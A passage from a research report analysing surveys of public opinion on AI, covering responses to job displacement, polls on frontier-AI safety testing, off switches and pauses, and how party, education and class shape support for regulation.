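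In every scenario, people reacted at least as strongly to prices as to jobs. A movement built on job losses alone could therefore struggle, since a voter who dislikes layoffs may care just as much about cheap phones. The result also fits with the finding that most Spanish workers welcomed new technology at work. However, the survey presented price cuts as certain and stated their size. In real life, shoppers rarely know that a machine made something cheaper, while laid-off workers know they have lost their jobs, so the survey may overstate the influence of prices.

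Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most clearly. Democrats were generally positive about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more sceptical when it threatened jobs. Support among Republicans and Canadians also varied more from scenario to scenario. The researchers called this an emerging partisan divide and added in their 2024 account that it was not yet entrenched.

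After the scenarios, respondents rated several possible government responses from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support).

| Response | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.0 | about 3.5 |
| Immigration restrictions | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Trade restrictions | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Regulation came second overall and higher social spending third, although Republicans were much less keen on the spending.

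Retraining is fairly popular with every political group and is the first choice of all except Republicans. Among Republicans, immigration restrictions came first by about half a point, and retraining was roughly level with trade restrictions. These figures contradict the *Foreign Affairs* article, which reports that people of every party put retraining first, and Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, which repeats the claim.

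Retraining may also be popular partly because the term is vague. Magistro points out in the Northeastern interview that it could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI doesn't do well. Our claims handler might be happy to spend a few weeks learning new software but hate the idea of training for a year as a nurse. Respondents could also approve of as many policies as they liked, unlike in the OECD fund question, so their agreement with retraining on a five-point scale shows little about what voters would give up for it.

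### Politicians are more optimistic than the public

Many politicians would be glad to offer retraining, because they tend to think like Complementers. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, again using latent class analysis to group people. Politicians most often saw technology as complementary to workers and favoured long-term responses. Citizens were more likely to think it would replace workers and preferred protection against short-term harm.

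The gap between politicians and the public persisted after the researchers adjusted for the main differences in the two groups' make-up, so it is probably not simply a matter of class or education. Holding office may itself matter. A councillor who wants investment in her town, for example, hears a lot about growth, and her own job is not yet a target for automation.

Experience of automation seems to make politicians less hopeful. In communities where earlier technology had a large effect on work, politicians were more sceptical about its economic benefits. The communities compared also differ in other ways, such as how well their economies have done. Still, the comparison suggests that politicians' optimism could fade as AI's effects become visible.

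Even politicians who believe in retraining may not deliver it. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, the people who expect to profit from a technology have good reason to promise help to everyone else before it spreads, because they need support. Once the technology is in place, they no longer need that support, and the promised help tends to arrive late or underfunded. Immigration restrictions have practical advantages for a government that wants to act quickly, because deportations rarely require a new law and ministers can count the results.

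Governments have some reason to make the effort. The article cites work by the political economist Yotam Margalit, which found that in the United States under George W. Bush, governing parties did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining. It also cites research by Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser on European democracies, which found that people who turn to far-right parties after an economic setback tend to stay with them. If both findings hold for AI, help that arrives five years late will win back few of the voters it was meant for.

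### What happens when people use the technology

Most of these studies compare people who already differ in many ways, but Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

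Haslberger and colleagues had expected the usual pattern, in which people notice what a technology can do, fear for their jobs and demand more help from the state. But on average, people who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs than people who didn't. The users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

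Yet people who had used ChatGPT did want more from the state. Their support for government-provided training clearly rose, and there was weaker evidence that their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs rose too. They also placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users felt safe themselves but worried about others, which political scientists call a sociotropic concern. If so, people who expect to gain from AI may be willing, for a while, to pay for those who lose.

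This is the closest thing to a causal test of the Complementers' outlook. A good experience with AI made people less interested in limiting it and more interested in training. If anything, it also increased their support for compensation. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people support the welfare state mainly out of fear for themselves.

The explanation for the result is less certain than the result itself. Haslberger and colleagues did not directly measure concern for others. They also asked about left-right position after the questions on social policy, so some participants may have called themselves left-wing because they had just agreed with several left-wing statements. The average effects also hide differences between men and women. Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men and fell by about the same amount among women.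 Only men became more supportive of training, and men were overrepresented in the sample.

In 2023, ChatGPT helped people with emails and summaries. Someone who watches a current system finish a whole day's work may be less relaxed about it.

Telling people when AI might take over human work has so far done little to make them worry about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which political scientists Menon and Zhang gave Americans different dates by which this might happen. Every date made people more aware of the risk, but only the most distant, 2060, made them significantly more worried about job losses. Perhaps they didn't believe the earlier dates. The survey took place in March 2024, and nearer dates may sound more plausible now.

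People who do feel exposed also differ in what they stand to lose. *What is Work For?* (2026) uses surveys of workers in four countries to group people by what they value in a job. Among older British workers who particularly valued community, those who feared that AI would replace them were more supportive of redistribution, by 0.18 standard deviations. Younger workers who saw work mainly as a source of money were the furthest to the left to begin with. These are small correlations, but they complicate Gallego and colleagues' argument about earlier technology, that workers want protection because money can't replace their colleagues. If that were so, people who care most about community should be the least satisfied with redistribution. These older British workers apparently wanted it anyway, though they might want protection as well.

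### Education or party?

In North America, party is currently a better predictor than education of who wants to delay job loss and who wants to help workers adapt. Republicans and Democrats differ over immigration and social spending as responses to AI, and in 2023 they also differed over whether AI would replace workers. Education is a weaker predictor than older research would suggest.

The British experiment has the most useful evidence. Among people who had not used ChatGPT for the tasks, graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to fear losing their jobs to technology and to want limits on some uses of AI. Graduates were slightly more likely to worry about losing out to someone with better technical skills (11% against 6%). They were also more supportive of benefits, guaranteed jobs and training, whereas graduates in the OECD survey wanted less compensation than other people.

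Among those who had used ChatGPT, the gaps in views on social policy disappeared, mainly because non-graduates moved to the left. Haslberger and colleagues treat this convergence as only suggestive. The study divided about a thousand people into four groups, and only one of the differences in effect was statistically significant. The convergence still counts against the idea that contact with AI automatically drives graduates and non-graduates apart.

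Education may matter more elsewhere. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed answers from over 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. It found that education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear of losing work to AI and robots. Fear alone, however, doesn't show whether someone would choose a training course or a robot tax.

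In the United States, the influences of education and party are hard to separate because graduates increasingly vote Democratic. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the policy commentator Ramamurti reports that people who voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris lean towards a universal basic income if AI takes over most jobs, whereas Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters prefer a government guarantee of work. This divide could reflect party, but it could also reflect education, since Schacht-Picozzi found that less-educated voters prefer job guarantees to redistribution.

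Some forms of protection don't divide the parties, either. *Canadians Want AI Regulated* (Fric and Fournier, 2026) describes an Angus Reid Institute poll in which Canadians broadly agreed across political lines that companies that replace workers with AI should pay for it. Canada also has a more generous welfare state than America. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) notes that the pattern could look different again in countries with stronger safety nets than either.

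In 2024, Republicans in the United States were more likely than Democrats to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but by June 2026 the pattern had reversed, and 75% of Democrats expected this compared with 68% of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Few adults' level of education changes in two years, so education is unlikely to explain the reversal.

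If beliefs about AI drive what people want from government, Democrats should now be moving towards automation taxes and tighter limits on the technology. If party loyalties matter more, Democrats may keep asking for training and social insurance, but more urgently. Magistro's new project, with four YouGov surveys of 2,000 Americans each over 18 months, should help to show which explanation is right.

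## How much support do rules for frontier AI have, and how firm is it?

People disagree about what governments should do for workers whom AI displaces, but most agree that companies should have to test their most powerful models before releasing them. In American polls from 2026, roughly six to nine people in ten support some form of testing or review, depending on the wording of the question. Most of that support remains after people hear counterarguments. It is less clear how far people want the rules to go, and few seem to base their vote on the issue.

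### Tests, off switches and pauses

The AI Policy Institute asked the most detailed questions, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute calls its research independent, but it campaigns for AI regulation. It recruited respondents through commercial web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote.

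The survey company Verasight polled 1,690 American adults a week later. In its report *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, a power at the core of any licensing scheme.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning programs that could surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% backed the bill (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos,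 2026) reports that, in another study a month later, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

| Measure | Pollster | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | AI Policy Institute | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 84% | 83% |
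| Required safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress | 68% | 72% | 63% |
| Required government review, not voluntary | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | AI Policy Institute | 55% | 55% | 49% |

British opinion seems to lean the same way, though the questions were less specific to frontier models. The 2,774 UK adults surveyed for *UK Compass* preferred safety to economic opportunity in all six of its trade-offs. One was about independent oversight, but the others covered subjects such as copyright, child safety and access to health service data.

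### From 82% to 21%

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), support for strict rules depended heavily on the alternative offered. As the table shows, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Respondents were also offered a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's systems until research proves it safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

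These policies differ slightly, because smarter-than-human AI may sound distant, while a ban on more powerful systems would start now. But the ban was identical when the share choosing it fell from 63% to 21%. Most people who chose it the first time apparently wanted some regulation and took the only kind offered.

Other pollsters' results fit this explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development, and more wanted to slow it down (47%) than to stop it until the systems' safety could be evaluated (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

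| What people could choose | Share choosing a halt |
|---|---|
| Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Four options for the pace of development | 30% |
| A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

A campaigner for a pause can quote the first row and an AI company the last, and both will be quoting a real poll.

The institute's headline result is that 78% chose mandatory standards and 8% chose no regulation. The institute says it mostly presented policies with the strongest objections to them, but it didn't do so for this question. Its description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while its description of no regulation didn't mention any benefits, such as faster innovation.

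In eight other questions, the institute did give the main arguments for and against a proposal. Support in those ranged from 55% to 71%, compared with 82–86% for three statements presented without arguments, which people could agree with, disagree with or say they were unsure about. The proposals differ, so the arguments may not explain the whole gap. Some of it is probably agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, especially when people are bored or have no firm view. The institute could have checked for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, but it did not. One of the three statements also began with the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and then proposed that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, which is hard to disagree with after accepting the claim.

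The AI Policy Institute emphasises that support held up across several wordings, and says it used split samples, in which different people see different versions of a question. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that practically the whole sample answered all six questions about testing, review and who should set standards. Someone who has just backed a review process in one question has an obvious reason to back it in the next, to be consistent.

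### How wide is the party gap?

The institute describes partisan differences as negligible. Its off-switch question seems to support this, with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans in favour, but a poll of this size can't measure such a gap very precisely.

The sample included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. The standard error of a percentage measures how far it is likely to stray by chance. It equals √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of people. This gives √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 362), or 1.71 points, for the Democrats and √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 339), or 2.04 points, for the Republicans. Chance can push the two figures in opposite directions, so the standard error of the gap is larger than either, at √(1.71² + 2.04²), or 2.66 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, 5.2 points, so the true gap could be anything from about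 zero to 10 points.

Even that is too precise, because weighting makes estimates noisier. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, but the institute reports 4.2. If weighting affects the party figures equally, the margin on the gap grows to about 7 points, so the result could be anywhere from Republicans being 2 points keener to Democrats being 12 points keener. It would take about 700 people from each party to bring the margin down to 5 points. The poll therefore doesn't clearly establish a gap between the parties or rule one out.

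Other gaps between the parties in the same poll are too wide to dismiss. The report says the widest is 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favour more. But 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, which is a wider gap of 17 points, with a margin of error of 9 or 10. Majorities of both parties want some regulation, though Democrats seem more willing to accept a drastic measure if the alternative is none.

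Which party is more supportive also varies between questions. When the institute described safety tests that the federal government was already carrying out with AI companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour. When it asked about a formal review like the one for new drugs, without mentioning any existing programme, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were in favour. Democrats may have been reacting to the Trump administration's role in the existing programme, though the format of the questions also differed.

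Margins of error don't account for the possibility that people who join web panels differ from everyone else. In the institute's poll, concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to have reversed the pattern, so one of the samples may well misrepresent young people.

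### Does the sponsor matter?

Poll sponsors choose the questions, the answer options and the results they advertise. The Australian foundation Minderoo runs a campaign for safe AI. In its *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), 69% of Australians favour strict over minimal rules once the pollster removes a third option, a "balanced" approach. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, gathers polls by many organisations under headings that favour regulation in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, voters in states with competitive Senate races prefer regulation by 81% to 6% when the alternative is no regulation.

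Journalists can make poll results harder to interpret by leaving out the question wording. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprinted USA Today article, says that 68% of the institute's respondents would support a formal review process. It omits the alternative they were offered, a system in which the government mostly relies on companies to test their own models.

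Campaigning sponsors probably add some points to their figures, but pollsters with quite different interests also find large majorities. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to strengthen America's position in technology. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) favoured keeping the rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a national poll by Fox News, whose audience is mostly conservative, preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

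### What would people give up?

Some pollsters mention a drawback of regulation in their questions, usually slower progress or an advantage for China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A majority did, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted the rules than didn't. In March 2025, when the only stated drawback was that American companies would be less competitive globally, a majority in every party had chosen stricter rules. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support,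 though opinion may also have shifted in the intervening year.

These results are impressive only if people mind what they would be giving up. In the Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and for them a slowdown is a benefit. Falling behind China doesn't seem to alarm most people either. Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all. The first two groups add up to 77%, close to the 79% in Gallup's poll who called it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others.

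Nobody in these surveys had to weigh safety rules against a personal sacrifice. A pollster could ask whether people would accept paying more for a subscription or waiting another year for a better medical tool. Magistro and colleagues found that prices affected opinion on AI at least as much as jobs did, so sacrifices like these might reduce support for safety rules more than the prospect of China taking the lead.

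Counterarguments don't seem to reduce support much. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey in which 1,202 adults read a briefing and the best arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. The proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about people's lives, in fields such as hiring, banking and health care, and not frontier models as such. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that excessive caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79% still wanted a government test before anyone could use such a program, with similar support among Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%). Because respondents had considered the opposing case, their support is more credible than agreement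 with a one-line statement. But they heard that case from neutral researchers, and a politician they trust might sway them more.

### Agreeing on the aim but not the machinery

Many people know little about what they would be regulating. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Claude, made by Anthropic, a leading AI company. Minderoo found that 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan.

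This matters most for the details of a law. The institute's report describes several quite different ways to build an off switch: governments could control the specialised chips on which frontier models run, operators could cut off access to a model, or someone could shut down a data centre's power and network connections. The survey question didn't specify a method. A shop owner who wants an off switch may not want a federal official to be able to disable her accounting software.

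People also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48% wanted the government to do so and 37% the companies themselves. About as many people wanted companies to write a shared set of rules (53%) as wanted the government to write them (54%), and respondents could apparently choose both. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% company-led ones. That preference may reflect distrust of the companies more than enthusiasm for a federal AI agency, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

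### Opinions that few people vote on

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not name AI among their top two issues.

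People who tell pollsters that extinction is likely probably don't all mean it literally. They give up nothing by saying so, or by calling regulation urgent, as nearly eight in ten voters did in a Fox News poll described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). People have to weigh AI against other issues only when they rank their priorities, and they usually rank it lower. In the November 2026 midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026).

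Voters in the same elections also decided local ballot measures, which are better evidence than a survey, though these concerned data centres and not frontier models. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the American free-market magazine Reason, counts 41 such measures, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centres won all but two. Only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll had named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll, and that most Republicans, too, opposed having a new one in their area.

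An issue that hardly anyone ranks first can still win easily when people vote on it separately. It helped candidates less. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres and voters saw no difference between the candidates on the issue.

Frontier AI rules would probably be harder to pass than a local ban on data centres. A data centre is a large building nearby that people blame for their electricity bills, and the places that voted presumably had organised opponents. A testing requirement for AI models would address no such local grievance, and it would normally go through a legislature, where its low salience would count against it.

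These polls suggest that a law requiring safety tests would start out popular with both parties' voters, and that complaints about slower innovation wouldn't be enough to defeat it. A temporary ban would be easier to defeat, because its opponents could offer safety standards instead. The polls are a poor guide to how support would change once a law had noticeable drawbacks, an agency that people might distrust, and a party leader campaigning against it. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment on AI regulation can separate the effects of a rule's individual features, but its respondents were also judging laws that no politician they vote for had attacked.

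## Do education and class divide people over AI regulation?

Education and class divide people only slightly over whether AI needs rules, with the better educated and better paid more supportive of them. There is some evidence of a wider class gap over what the rules should achieve and who should write them, but part of that gap probably reflects differences between countries.

### Safety or innovation, governments or companies

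For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey firm Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people per country from its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents first said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, and it ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Each person then took part in a conjoint experiment, choosing between nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

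- The purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation.
- The rule-makers were government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules were national or international.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred government over companies and international over national rules by only about 3 points each.

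The 12 points somewhat understate how many people put safety first. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. To produce the overall figure, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39% when the purposes differed (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%).

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom (22 points), Germany (21) and the United States (17). It was 3 points in India and 1 in China, neither statistically significant. The preference hardly varied between the workplace, policing and warfare. However, people had no clear preference about whether government or companies should make the rules for AI at work.

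### Who agrees that AI needs rules

In Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates, agreement that AI requires regulation rose with education, income and age when the other characteristics were held constant. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.66 points higher than people who hadn't finished secondary school, and high earners scored 0.62 points higher than low earners. Each gap is about 0.4 standard deviations.

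The gap between graduates and everyone else, which matters so much in modern politics, is much smaller. People who had finished secondary school but had no degree scored 0.50 points above the least-educated group, and graduates scored only 0.16 points higher than that, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

The least-educated group is also hard to reach online. It made up only 3% of the British sample, or about 60 people, and the weighting counted some respondents up to 16 times to compensate. Inattention may have widened the gap too. About 39% of all respondents failed an attention check, and people who click at random average about 4, the middle of the scale. If people with little schooling clicked at random more often, they would look less keen on regulation than they are.

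Occupation made no significant difference. Managers and professionals scored almost the same as manual workers, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign that concern about job losses is widespread. But the survey question didn't mention jobs, so it is weak evidence for that interpretation. The estimate also controls for education and income, which account for much of the difference between managers and manual workers. Without that adjustment, managers would probably support regulation somewhat more than manual workers.

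### Professionals put less weight on safety

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people they call elites, who had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The comparison leaves out everyone in between, 43% of the sample.

Both elites and non-elites preferred safety to innovation, but the preference was 8.5 points weaker among elites. Elites' preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger than that of non-elites. The two groups did not clearly differ over national and international rules.

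The people who agree most that AI needs regulation can also care less about safety because the two questions measure different things. The first is whether there should be rules at all. In the experiment, every option is a rule, and people choose what it is for. A hospital manager might strongly agree that AI needs regulation because clear legal standards would let her buy diagnostic software without fear of a lawsuit. One of the hospital's cleaners might have no strong opinion about regulation in general but feel that any rules should keep patients safe. The manager would score higher on the first question, and the cleaner would choose safety more often in the experiment.

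The first finding gives little basis for class conflict, because a party that opposed all AI rules would struggle to find a social class that agreed with it. The second would be more useful to a politician who wanted to divide people, since she could accuse well-off professionals of risking everyone else's safety.

But a typical safety law combines a goal that appeals more to non-elites with a rule-maker that appeals more to elites. In a choice between government rules to promote safety and company rules to promote innovation, elites are 8.5 points less attracted than non-elites by the safety goal and 8.6 points more attracted by having government write the rules, so the two gaps cancel out. The gaps can reasonably be added because the two features had largely independent effects in the experiment. The class gap would reach about 17 points if the choice were between government rules to promote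 innovation and company rules to promote safety, but legislatures debate the first kind of choice much more often.

### A gap between classes or between countries?

The elite comparison pools all seven countries, and Lundgren and Tallberg report no adjustment for country. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China also had the largest shares of graduates. People in these two countries cared least about putting safety first, so the elite group would look less concerned about safety even if class made no difference within any country.

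The mix of countries alone could account for most of the 8.5-point gap. If elites and non-elites in each country had identical views, and education and income were unrelated within each country, the mix would still make elites' preference for safety about 7 points weaker, by a rough calculation. The true effect is probably smaller, because the calculation leaves out occupation and the survey weights, which reduce the influence of well-educated Indians.

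By the same calculation, where people live explains less than 1 point of the gap over who should write the rules. The elites' stronger preference for government therefore looks like a real class difference, while their weaker preference for safety may mostly reflect where they live. Both results come from an unplanned analysis and need repeating within single countries.

### Graduates like AI more but still want rules

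For years, graduates have been more enthusiastic about AI than other people. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), graduates were 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI than people with the least education. In a more recent Verasight survey, 54% of American graduates thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 43% of people with a high school education or less.

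The British survey in the UK Compass report *What the UK public thinks about AI* shows why this enthusiasm need not weaken support for rules. University-educated people were more likely to be excited about AI than people who left education at 16 or earlier (25% against 15%). But 63% of the university-educated were mainly concerned about it, not far below the 72% of non-graduates. Among all respondents, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure and only 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines, so no large group can be strongly opposed to such laws.

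In Germany, too, education and income were only weakly related to support for AI regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, 90% of whom wanted legal requirements for AI. In their statistical model, education accounted for 0.3% of the variation in support and income for 0.6%, compared with 13.4% for how people intended to vote. Even the political gap was modest, with support at 94% among voters on the left and 88% among those on the right.

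None of these results is specifically about frontier models. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) comes closer, with a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was to monitor and oversee "the most capable AI systems", meaning those that rival or exceed human abilities, and 78% gave a score of 6 or more out of 10.

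They also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were nearly three times as high in households with $100,000 or more a year as in those with under $25,000, and the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were more than twice as high. The richer households were not significantly more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

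This only partly fits the elites' preference for government in the seven-country survey. Well-off Americans seem to like governments and companies working together, an option that Lundgren and Tallberg did not offer. The questions also differ, since one is about running a powerful system and the other is about writing the rules for it. And Sargent and colleagues left education out of their model, so education may explain some of the income gap.

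### What working-class people want

For *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Short and Casper surveyed 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025 about 18 proposals for governing AI. A majority supported 17 of them, and 75% of all the answers were supportive. Proposals to require labels on AI-generated content were the most popular, with 91% support on average, and proposals to slow the overall pace of AI development were the least popular, at 38%.

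Research on earlier technology might have suggested otherwise, because Spanish workers who worried about machines wanted to slow them down. But slowing AI development in general is not the same as keeping a particular machine out of a workplace. The US workers may also not have been especially worried, since working-class people don't necessarily feel at risk. The sample is small, comes from three states that usually vote Democratic, and has no middle-class respondents, so it can't show a class gap.

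A larger poll, commissioned by the progressive campaign group Working Families Power, asked just over 2,500 working-class voters more directly about jobs. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 73% were worried that AI would cause job losses in the United States. The New Republic reports that they supported temporary limits on new data centres and a large retraining programme, funded partly by a tax on big companies that replace workers with AI. They apparently saw no conflict between training workers and making automation more expensive, though the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they had to.

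In Britain, people at both ends of the class scale report similar levels of worry about AI. *What the UK public thinks about AI* sorts people into six types by their attitudes to AI. In the most middle-class type, where 72% of people are in the professional, managerial and administrative grades, 81% are concerned. In the least middle-class type, where 48% are in those grades, 83% are concerned. The two types differ far more in their experience of AI tools, which 82% of the first have used, compared with 31% of the second.

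Participants in the British focus groups talked about AI in terms of class. A former teacher in Lancashire said it was for "those people up there", and a retired man in the West Midlands spoke of the 1% controlling the 99%. In the survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% thought the working or middle class would be the main beneficiaries.

This is a strong sense of "us" and "them", which some scholars regard as essential to a cleavage. But it separates the very rich from nearly everyone else. A professional and a warehouse worker can both think of themselves as part of the 99%, so this kind of resentment won't necessarily divide their classes and might even unite them.

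### Age and gender

Education can be compared with age and gender in three of these surveys.

| Measure | Education | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that AI requires regulation, on a 7-point scale (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Graduates 0.16 above people with secondary schooling and 0.66 above people with less | No difference | Over-65s 0.60 above under-35s |
| Variation in support for legal requirements in Germany (Cremaschi and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
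| More concerned than excited about AI in the UK (*What the UK public thinks about AI*) | University-educated 63%, non-graduates 72% | Women 10 points above men | 18–24s 63%, over-55s 78% |

Gender affects how people feel about AI at least as much as education does. British men were almost twice as likely as women to be excited about it (25% against 13%). Among specific risks, the gender gap was widest for children's safety, which worried 65% of women and 51% of men. Yet in the seven-country survey, men and women were equally likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Women's greater worry doesn't seem to make them more likely to want rules in general, perhaps because so many men want them too.

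Older people are more worried about AI and, across the seven countries, more supportive of regulation. The pattern is less clear in the United States. In the first survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in February and March, 70% of people under 30 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those aged 30 to 49 and 73% of those aged 65 and over. By June and July, the Center found, the figures were 74% for the under-30s and 70% for the oldest group. Each of these age groups contained only 200 to 300 people, so the change of order means little, but people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to think the government had done too little both times.

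*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that the effects of age, gender and education depended on the social setting and the type of AI. Hardly any of the studies covered artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking), although much of frontier AI regulation is about it.

### Comparison with the gap over social investment

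The table compares the gaps over AI regulation with those over jobs and welfare policy. All the AI figures come from Lundgren and Tallberg. The jobs figures come from Busemeyer and colleagues, except those on occupation, which come from Häusermann and colleagues.

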